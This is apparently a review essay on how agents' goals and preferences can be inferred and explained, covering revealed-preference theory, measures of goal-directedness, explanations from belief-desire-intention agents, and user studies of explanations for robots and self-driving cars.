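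In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When only the medium and small apples are offered, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by size fits both choices, since the guest first picks medium over small and then small over medium. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference that covers both the apple and the setting. All three explanations fit the choices, but Dietrich and List argue that they lead to different predictions about what the guest would honestly report and how the guest would behave elsewhere. Economists can look for evidence that distinguishes the explanations.

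*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* deals with a similar case by letting utility depend on more than goods. Emily cannot decide between a red and a blue mug and buys the red one. Later, she refuses to swap it for the blue one plus £1. Her refusal breaks the rule of maximising expected utility if her utility depends only on mugs and money, but follows it if she also minds giving up something she owns. Adding this dislike is plausible because many people behave this way and psychologists have independent theories of why. Adding features without such support leads to stampyness.

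Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, uses this practice to argue for the behavioural view. We ordinarily explain why someone drank from a mug by citing a simple desire, such as wanting coffee. But a preference in decision theory has to cover everything that matters to the choice: coffee in the morning, on a day when the person is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes this detailed, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. A preference in the theory is therefore not the desire that explains the choice. It is better to treat preferences as descriptions of choice and infer the simpler desires from their pattern.

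Another advantage of the behavioural view is that it is general. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. Thoma argues that if the choices are consistent, economists can describe them all with the same mathematics without specifying the psychology behind them. Thoma's earlier *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts one limit, which is that the description of the options must take account of the agent's mental states, particularly its beliefs. For example, a robot that never detected the vase did not choose between breaking it and sparing it.

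*A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) defends the behavioural view against the objections that its explanations are circular and that they give no causes. Vredenburgh replies that both objections assume a theory of explanation that behaviourists should reject. They should instead adopt a unificationist theory, on which people explain facts by fitting many of them into a few patterns. On this theory, ten utilities that account for hundreds of choices explain those choices, but Shah's function does not, because it has a separate entry for each action.

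The right reading may also depend on the purpose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing how agents choose, but argues that the behavioural reading is essential for saying how they should choose. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that all the recent defences of the behavioural reading fail.

The mentalists have the stronger case when someone is trying to find a fault in a machine, because that person needs to know what to change. Two robots might both avoid the hall, one because it penalises broken vases and the other because it penalises polished floors. They make the same choices in this house, so a behavioural summary could give them the same utilities. But only the first would spare a vase on a carpet, and an owner would have to edit a different weight to correct the second.

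### When is a goal the better description?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not require looking inside the agent. He distinguishes several ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett thinks people are justified in taking the intentional stance when it helps them predict its behavior.

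*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive. Even so, "it wants to win at Go" is a short and useful description of it, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

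Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Their observer first gives equal probability to two hypotheses: the system is a device that reacts to its inputs, or it is an agent that pursues a goal. The observer then works out the probability of the behaviour under each hypothesis, D for the device and A for the agent. Bayes' rule gives A / (A + D) as the probability that the system is an agent.

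They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. Described as an agent, it has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but can make mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under each description, so a lower number means a better description, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by about 2.7.

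| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. Even the long detour to the blue balloon counts as agent behaviour, because a device would have been unlikely to get there. A simple reaction rule predicts the path of the triangle that turned at walls much better than "it wants to avoid walls" does, although that explanation sounds reasonable. For the random path, both hypotheses do slightly worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would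 score about 139. An observer could invent a goal to fit that path, but neither a goal nor a reflex would have helped to predict it.

The triangle whose goal changes shows how to allow a more complicated goal without making the explanation empty. If the agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1, which is worse than the device hypothesis. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal change, the score improves to 30.3. But their method penalises each change by giving it a low probability, so explaining every step by a new goal would score poorly.

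The paper's more general version similarly makes a utility function less probable the more bits it takes to describe. Each entry in the list that makes up Shah's function would then lower the function's probability. The answer still depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and what starting probability the observer gives each one, and Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective.

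### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett's idea, but measures the degree to which a system pursues a goal instead of sorting systems into two kinds. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it maximises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

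In their main example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer considers a range of imaginary mice that want cheese but differ in how reliably they go for it, and makes no other assumptions about them. The one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time gives the best predictions. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the real mouse's moves is

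0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function leaves MEG unchanged, as it should. MEG is zero for a system that acts at random, and for any system measured against a utility function that its actions cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making MEG negative for systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

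MEG compares a goal with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical rule. A mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese would therefore get the maximum score even if it did so by reflex. When the utility function is unknown, the observer searches a class of candidates for the one that predicts best, so the score also depends on which utility functions the observer allows. If that class included Shah's function, every perfectly predictable system would get the maximum score.

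In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such number can be an objective measure. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so the mouse's MEG is zero however it moves, and the measure cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as affecting the outcome depends on how the observer sets up the model. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

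Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious objection concerns how finely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, they add, because a researcher who searches a neural network for a goal must first decide what would count as having that goal. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

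For someone who wants to correct an agent, a goal that fits its choices well may be enough, as long as the fit holds in the situations that matter. They can also narrow down the goal with further choices, as with the stamp collector. Offering the mouse bread on one side and cheddar on the other helps to distinguish hunger from a liking for cheese. Replacing the cheddar with brie tests whether any cheese will do. Some descriptions will still predict the same choice in every test anyone can arrange, and no one can tell from behaviour alone which of those is right.

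## A coffee-fetching agent that gives both goals and preferences as reasons

An observer has to work out the mouse's goal from where it runs. Other agents store their goals in their programs, so an explanation can quote them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a coffee-fetching agent that can give both goals and preferences as reasons. The agent can get coffee from three places. The kitchen machine makes poor coffee for free but needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has an office machine that makes decent coffee, also for free, but only when she is there. A shop sells good coffee.

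### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The agent follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues with its actions. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, summarises Bratman's account of practical reasoning as having two stages, in which the agent decides what to bring about and then how. For the second stage, programmers usually write a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (wanting coffee), a condition (having money) and a list of steps.

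Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why an agent should store its intentions instead of recalculating the best action at every moment. They were building an air traffic system that was being tested at Sydney airport. Winds shift and other aircraft arrive while such a system is still calculating, so constant recalculation wastes time it needs for acting. But if it carries out every plan to the end, it may fail because the situation has changed. A stored intention lets the system continue with its plan and reconsider only when something significant happens.

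Rao and Georgeff also show how the design relates to decision theory. They start with a tree of possible actions and events, with probabilities for the events and payoffs for the final outcomes. They split it into one tree for each way the uncertain events might turn out. The probabilities of these trees become the agent's beliefs, the payoffs become its desires, and the best course of action becomes its intention. Designers often have no good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs, so Rao and Georgeff then replace each one with a yes or a no.

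A desire of this kind is a goal with only two levels of utility, satisfied or unsatisfied. All three sources satisfy the desire for coffee, so the agent needs another way to choose between them. In many BDI languages, according to de Silva and colleagues, the choice between usable plans is arbitrary or follows the order in which the programmer listed them. Winikoff's explanations add preferences between the options, which restore the ranking that a two-level goal leaves out, but not how much utility each option gives.

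### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows how an agent's goals break down into smaller goals and finally into actions. Some goals require every step below them. Others are choice points, where the agent picks one option whose condition holds. The coffee agent's tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
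      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office, take a pod, make coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get coffee

When someone asks "why did you do X?", the algorithm collects three kinds of reason from the tree and the record of what happened:

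1. Desires are the goals above X. The algorithm leaves out choice points, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. Beliefs are the conditions that made X possible, together with the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The algorithm leaves out conditions that the agent's own earlier steps necessarily brought about, such as being at the shop when it gets coffee there.
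3. Valuings are preferences. At each choice point above X, the algorithm records that the agent preferred the option it took to every other option that was available.

The word "valuing" comes from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain behaviour. Malle found that people cite beliefs, desires, and positive or negative feelings about an action or its outcome.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. A colleague's card is available and the agent has money, but Ann is out. The algorithm returns six reasons if someone asks "Why did you get your own card?" and two if they ask "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

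| Reason | Kind | Given when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The algorithm uses the foil to filter out reasons. It finds the lowest goal that the action and the foil share, here "get a staff card", and keeps the choice made there. It leaves out the goals above both actions, the conditions on those goals, and any choices made higher up. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, because asking about this action implies that it was the first one the person found surprising.

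### Goals for ends, preferences for means

The second answer omits the desire for kitchen coffee because either card would have served it. A(X) is the set of goals above action X, and A(F) is the set above foil F. The full answer takes its desires from A(X), while the contrastive answer takes them only from the goals in A(X) that are not in A(F). This applies Lipton's point about shared causes to a program.

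A goal can therefore remain in a contrastive answer only if the foil would not have served it. If someone asks "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the agent can still answer "I wanted kitchen coffee", because going to the shop would not have got it kitchen coffee. But the person can then ask why it wanted kitchen coffee rather than shop coffee. Both are ways of getting coffee, so the shared goal of coffee cannot explain the choice, and the agent has to say that it preferred the kitchen. Kitchen coffee, the end in the first question, is one of the means in the second. At each level, the agent explains a choice between ends by a goal and a choice between means to the same end by a preference.

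The tree also limits which goals people can ask about. The algorithm accepts a foil only if it branches off from the action at some choice point, so it can't answer "Why did you get coffee rather than carry on working?" Answering that would require a larger tree containing both options.

The filter keeps some reasons it should remove. Under Winikoff's definitions, the question about the shop returns all six reasons, including Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, though neither distinguishes the kitchen from the shop. The filter removes reasons above the point where the action and the foil separate, but keeps every reason below it on the agent's side. A contrastive question therefore shortens the answer most when the foil is close to what the agent did. If the person names no foil, the algorithm includes every reason that would appear for at least one possible foil. For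 the agent's own card, that again gives all six.

Sometimes an explanation contains only a belief. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari apply Winikoff's method to a robot that ordered beer online instead of taking one from the fridge. Both actions served the goal of bringing its owner a beer, so the explanation omits the goal and gives only the belief that the fridge had none. This answer is complete, but it doesn't show what the robot prefers. Similarly, "Ann was not in her office" explains why the coffee agent did not use her machine, but not whether it would have used it if she had been there.

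Davies and Esfandiari's method searches the agent's log for the event that made the foil impossible, such as the moment the robot found the fridge empty. They acknowledge that when the foil was also possible, the log is not always enough to explain why the agent chose one plan over another. Explaining that choice would require a record of how the program selected the plan.

### Preferences without numbers

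The valuing "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" is a utility comparison without numbers. It ranks the two options but doesn't show how far apart their utilities are, so, as with the book robot, it is not enough to predict choices under uncertainty.

The algorithm also infers the agent's preference from the choice that the preference is meant to explain. It counts every available option the agent didn't take as less preferred, even if the agent just took the first plan on its list. If a programmer had put the kitchen plan first by mistake, the agent would still report a preference for kitchen coffee. Shah's utility function has the same weakness, because it gives the highest score to whatever the agent did.

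In an earlier version of the example, from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, the coffee is for an academic called Jo, who cares most about quality, then money, then distance. The paper specifies that the shop and Ann's office are both better than the kitchen. The 2026 agent has money and goes to the kitchen anyway, so the algorithm reports the opposite preference. If that agent were working for Jo, the report would be a useful sign that something was wrong. But Jo could not tell from it whether the agent had the wrong preferences or had none and was following the order of its plans.

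The earlier version can give more detail, because programmers label each option with its quality, cost and distance. The agent can then explain that it chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. This explanation compares the options feature by feature, so Jo would see at once that cost and distance had outweighed quality, but it leaves out how much each feature counted.

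### How much shorter are contrastive answers?

A contrastive explanation is selected from the full one, so it can never be longer. To measure how much shorter it is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. These settings were based on an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, the program compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

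The median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once the full explanation had more than about 10 reasons. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two other trees, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics. These figures give every valid foil equal weight, but people ask about the alternatives they expected, so the typical reduction in practice could be larger or smaller.

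### The 2026 study of pancakes and drones

Winikoff then recruited people online to find out whether they preferred the shorter answers and whether the answers helped them. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses after removing people who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping a search-and-rescue team. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, all three groups compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario.

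| What the machine did | Contrastive explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not yet at the station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a responder | It was there with supplies it had not yet delivered | No clear preference |
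| Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

The full explanation for mixing by hand added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and to make pancakes, which few people would have needed to be told.

The spatula answer probably did badly because it used the wrong foil. The algorithm contrasted using the spatula with flipping the pancake by throwing it, and so removed the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have been thinking of throwing it. The charging station example has a similar problem. The foil was charging the battery, and the algorithm removed the low battery because it was a reason for both actions. But the drone had just agreed to guide a responder, so people were more likely to wonder why it wasn't doing that, and the low battery would have explained that. Winikoff advises letting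 users name the foil themselves.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, and felt they understood it better in the second. The result for understanding is weak because Winikoff tested six scenarios separately, and six independent tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one "significant" result when there is no real difference. People rated the two kinds of explanation about equally for quality and level of detail.

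Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. In the spatula and charging station scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read nothing (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Yet people had preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one in both scenarios, so they may prefer explanations that don't reassure them. Winikoff suspects that explanations which are too long or complex reduce confidence, and cites an earlier study that suggested telling people what they already knew might have had a similar effect. Trust in the drone may also have been low simply because the full explanation in the last two scenarios cited guiding a responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies.

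All the machines in the study behaved sensibly, so greater trust was the right response. Winikoff did not test whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a bad objective. If the drone had abandoned responders because its designers gave too much weight to a full battery, an explanation that reduced people's confidence would have been better.

The study also does not compare goals with preferences, because none of its twelve explanations contained a preference. The full explanations combined goals with beliefs, and the contrastive ones contained only beliefs.

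### What people think of goals and preferences as reasons

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested these reasons more directly in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, which asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did surprising things. In one scenario, a user tells the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. Explanations that gave only the robot's high-level goal scored an average of 1.59 out of 5 for usefulness, while those that gave the relevant circumstances, such as the dishwasher being closed, scored 4.38. The user had just given the robot its goal, so hearing it again told them nothing new. Explanations that give a goal may be more useful when the listener would otherwise have to guess it. People judging self-driving cars, for example, have rated explanations that cite a purpose highly.

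Participants in Winikoff and Sidorenko's (2023) *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* tended to favour explanations that included preferences. They imagined that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled, and ranked five explanations for the purchase. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. The most popular explanation combined preferences with beliefs and left out the goal.

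In that study, however, the assistant also gave reasons for its preference, saying that the bus was the quickest option and that it believed speed mattered most to the user. In an earlier survey, which Winikoff and colleagues summarise, 109 people ranked explanations of the coffee agent's choice that listed bare preferences and reasoned comparisons separately. One of the two most popular explanations compared the options feature by feature, for instance saying that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three groups, the least popular explanation was simply that this was the best possible coffee available. The exception was the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best.

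## Self-driving cars: which explanations people rate as better

People who had just told a kitchen robot what to do gained nothing from hearing its goal repeated. A passenger in a self-driving car also knows the destination, but may have to guess why the car has braked or changed lanes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain such behaviour and which explanations they rate as better.

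The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with a blue car whose actions needed explaining. In one, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child appears from behind a truck. Each of 54 people watched seven scenes, knowing where the car was heading, and answered several prompts in their own words. The table shows three of the prompts, with answers about the pedestrians and average ratings out of 5.

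| Prompt | What it asked for | A well-rated answer | A badly rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the car acted as it did "over different actions to reach its goal" | To obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced the car | The waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
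| Counterfactual | Changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit the people (2.13) |

Another 382 people rated the answers to these prompts. Each watched one scene, this time without learning the car's destination, and judged 13 explanations of it. They scored how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these scores into one measure of quality. Raters also judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The researchers published the explanations and ratings as the HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions) dataset.

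People rated explanations written for the purpose prompt higher in quality than those written for the counterfactual prompt (β = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Explanations written for the mechanistic prompt had about the same advantage (β = 0.10, 0.05 to 0.14), so asking for a purpose worked no better than asking for a cause. Both effects are small compared with the differences between answers to the same prompt. Longer explanations generally got higher ratings, and the counterfactual ones were the longest, so length does not explain either effect.

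The best predictor of an explanation's rated quality was how much purpose raters saw in it, regardless of which prompt its writer had answered. The researchers removed one predictor at a time from a statistical model of quality and measured how well the model fit, with lower scores meaning a better fit. The fit was worst without perceived purpose, at 14,262, compared with 14,139 without references to road layout and traffic laws and 14,108 without references to other road users. But the same people judged purpose and quality together, so a rater who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on both.

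People also mentioned purposes without being asked. A fourth prompt asked writers only to describe what the car did, and 38% of their answers contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". Of the rated answers, 73% mixed at least two kinds of explanation, so the prompts did not produce three cleanly separate types.

The effect on trust was weak. Raters scored how much each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. The purpose prompt's advantage over the counterfactual prompt was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09. Winikoff's explanations did not significantly raise trust either.

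The researchers told half the writers that the blue car was self-driving and called it a "car" for the other half. This made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much purpose raters saw in them. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily take the intentional stance towards machines, describing them as if they had beliefs and desires. However, the researchers always called the car self-driving in their questions to the raters. The result therefore shows that people write similar explanations for both kinds of car, but the study did not test whether listeners would rate an explanation the same if they thought a human was driving.

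### Two kinds of counterfactual

Suppose a car stops because pedestrians are crossing. Gyevnar and colleagues contrast two counterfactual explanations of this:

- "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause and follows what happens to the action.
- "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action and follows what happens to the outcome.

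The explanation that changes the action gives a reason for stopping. It also compares utilities in ordinary words, with driving on as the foil. It describes what would have happened if the car had driven on and leaves the listener to infer that the car ranked this outcome lower.

Suppose the car's utility function subtracts 1 for every second of delay, and stopping takes 10 seconds. If a passenger is told that the car would have driven on if nobody had been there, they can infer that something about the pedestrians outweighed the delay, but it could be the harm to them, the traffic law or the damage to the bumper. The explanation that changes the action, by describing what would have happened if the car had driven on, narrows this down to a collision and implies that the car's expected loss from one was more than 10. But the same explanation would be true of a car whose utility function counted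 damage to the bumper and ignored injuries. An itemised comparison that listed injuries and damage separately would reveal this fault.

An explanation that imagines a different cause can reveal faults that one imagining a different action does not. For example, suppose a car stops for people only on marked crossings. "If I had not stopped, I would have hit them" sounds reasonable, but "If the same people had been crossing where there were no markings, I would not have stopped" is alarming. From the second explanation, the passenger can tell that something is wrong, though not whether the car fails to detect those people or gives them no weight.

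### What the prompts compared

Gyevnar and colleagues asked for changes to the scene in the counterfactual prompt, which called for explanations that change the cause. In the purpose prompt, they asked why the car took its actions over different ones, a contrastive question worded to emphasise alternatives in which the car acts differently. A writer could answer the purpose prompt with a goal ("to let the pedestrians cross") or with a comparison of outcomes ("because driving on would have hit them"), so the higher ratings for answers to this prompt do not show that people prefer goals to comparisons of outcomes.

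The counterfactual prompt also put its writers at a disadvantage. Raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did, but the writers had been asked only to describe changes, and told that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. In two scenes, one with a sharp bend and one where the car merges behind a truck, some writers struggled to think of any change that would have made a difference.

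Some writers changed the car's action anyway. The answer that it could have kept going, maybe hitting people, scored 2.13, and a similar one that mentioned a possible accident scored 3. Both answers describe what the car could have done without giving that as the reason it stopped, so their scores are not good evidence against comparing outcomes. A fair test would give listeners a goal and a comparison for the same action, written equally well and with the same foil.

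An earlier system shows how closely the two can be related. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe CEMA, a program that calculates purposes by comparing outcomes. To explain why a car changed lanes, CEMA works as follows:

1. It rewinds the scene to just before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which the scene could have continued.
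3. It separates the simulations in which the car changes lanes from those in which it does not.
4. It averages each part of the car's reward in both groups and subtracts one set of averages from the other. The parts include travel time, acceleration and collisions.
5. It ranks the parts by the size of the difference.

The largest difference is in travel time, so CEMA answers that the car changed lanes "to decrease the time to reach the goal". CEMA produces this answer by comparing outcomes item by item, although the wording resembles a goal-based explanation. When a passenger in another scene asks why the car did not stop to give way, CEMA uses the same kind of calculation to answer that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. This second answer explicitly compares the car's action with a foil, which is stopping.

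An explanation that gives only the top line can leave out what a passenger most needs to know. The passenger in the second scene had to ask separately if the car could have caused a collision, and CEMA replied that it would not have. If a car had saved two seconds by accepting a small risk of a crash, "to save time" would still have been true, but the passenger would also have needed to know the risk to judge whether the car was weighing the two properly.

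In a study of 200 people, CEMA's explanations scored about as high as the best human-written ones. This does not settle whether people prefer goals or comparisons, because CEMA also gives mechanistic explanations, such as "the other vehicle is slower than us". It does show that people can find explanations satisfying that a program has calculated from differences in reward.

### When people preferred counterfactuals

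Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found an advantage for counterfactuals in a simpler setting. Participants saw an app's decisions about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on details such as weight, drinks and food. For each of 16 cases, one group read a counterfactual explanation, such as that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. Two other groups read the same kinds of explanation from an app that judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle.

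The 177 participants in the first experiment rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases and did equally well with either kind of explanation. Average accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Gyevnar and colleagues cite this research to support the claim that counterfactuals help people predict a system, but this experiment found no such advantage.

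Counterfactuals did help when 173 other people had to decide for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. But counterfactuals worked better only for people safely under the limit, while causal explanations worked better for people over it. In both cases the more effective explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit, so part of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to danger.

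All these counterfactuals change an input to the app, so they are the same kind as "if the pedestrians had not been crossing". They suit a system that applies a formula to a few facts, because they show how a fact affects the verdict. The app takes no action that could serve a purpose, so it has no goal-based explanation to compare them with. Celar and Byrne also gave both groups the same information in different words, whereas the driving study's prompts led people to write about different things. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

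Which explanation people prefer also depends on what they want to do with it. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations of smart-home devices' behaviour, such as a lamp coming on unexpectedly. Their 17 participants tended to prefer counterfactual explanations when they wanted to fix a problem, and causal ones when they were short of time. Someone trying to correct a car's objective also wants to fix a problem, although changing that objective is much harder than changing a lamp's settings.

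### Liking an explanation and learning from it

The ratings in the driving study do not measure whether listeners understood the car's objective. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether explanations that cite a purpose help people predict what a car will do. The people who wrote the explanations saw only the animations, so they had to guess what the car was pursuing. The explanation about keeping pedestrians safe scored 4.8, and it would presumably have scored the same if the car had stopped to avoid damage to itself.

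An explanation that gives a convincing purpose may even make a fault harder to notice. The researchers warn that after an accident, a company could draw attention away from the car's designers by describing the car as if it were a person with intentions.

In two further experiments, Celar and Byrne tested explanations from a faulty system by reversing all the app's decisions and changing the explanations to match, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. People who saw the alcohol app rated its explanations as much less helpful than other people rated the chemical app's, because they knew enough about alcohol to recognise the mistakes. Counterfactual explanations had no significant advantage over causal ones.

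The people who noticed the mistakes still predicted the faulty app's decisions correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, because they kept expecting it to be right. For chemicals, the figure was 52%. People can therefore recognise that a system is wrong without knowing what it will do, and someone trying to correct an objective needs to know both.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes another system and partially tests what can be learned from its explanations. A language model uses a simulator to examine a driving scene. It can remove another vehicle, which changes a possible cause, or make a vehicle act differently and simulate what follows. The model then writes an explanation, and an evaluator uses it to choose the car's goal and next action, each from four options.

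With GPT-4.1 as the explainer, access to the simulator raised the evaluator's accuracy on goals from 59% to 73%, but lowered its preference score for the explanations from 2.86 to 2.50 out of 5. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 45% to 64% and preference fell from 2.81 to 2.36. These figures are uncertain, with standard errors of about 10 percentage points for accuracy. The evaluator was also a language model, and it often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances that people might not want. Still, the results illustrate how an explanation can be more informative but less popular. A goal in this test was a destination, so even a perfect score would not show that the evaluator knew how the car weighed delay against danger.

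### Finding purposes in recorded driving

Giving the explanations that people like requires a way to find out what a car's purposes are. Many self-driving cars rely on neural networks that contain no list of goals. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, estimate purposes from behaviour instead. They used 830 recordings of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving.

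The researchers first wrote a list of possible desires, each consisting of a situation and the actions that would satisfy the desire there. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, the situation is a moving car with a crossing and a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping. The list also includes unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign.

They then simplified each moment of driving into a state with eleven features, including speed, steering and whether a pedestrian is nearby. From the recordings, they calculated how often the car took each action in each state and which state came next. The car's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that, from its present state, it will reach the right situation and take one of the right actions. If this probability is at least one half, the method attributes the intention to the car. To explain an action, the method searches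 for a desire that the action makes the car more likely to fulfil.

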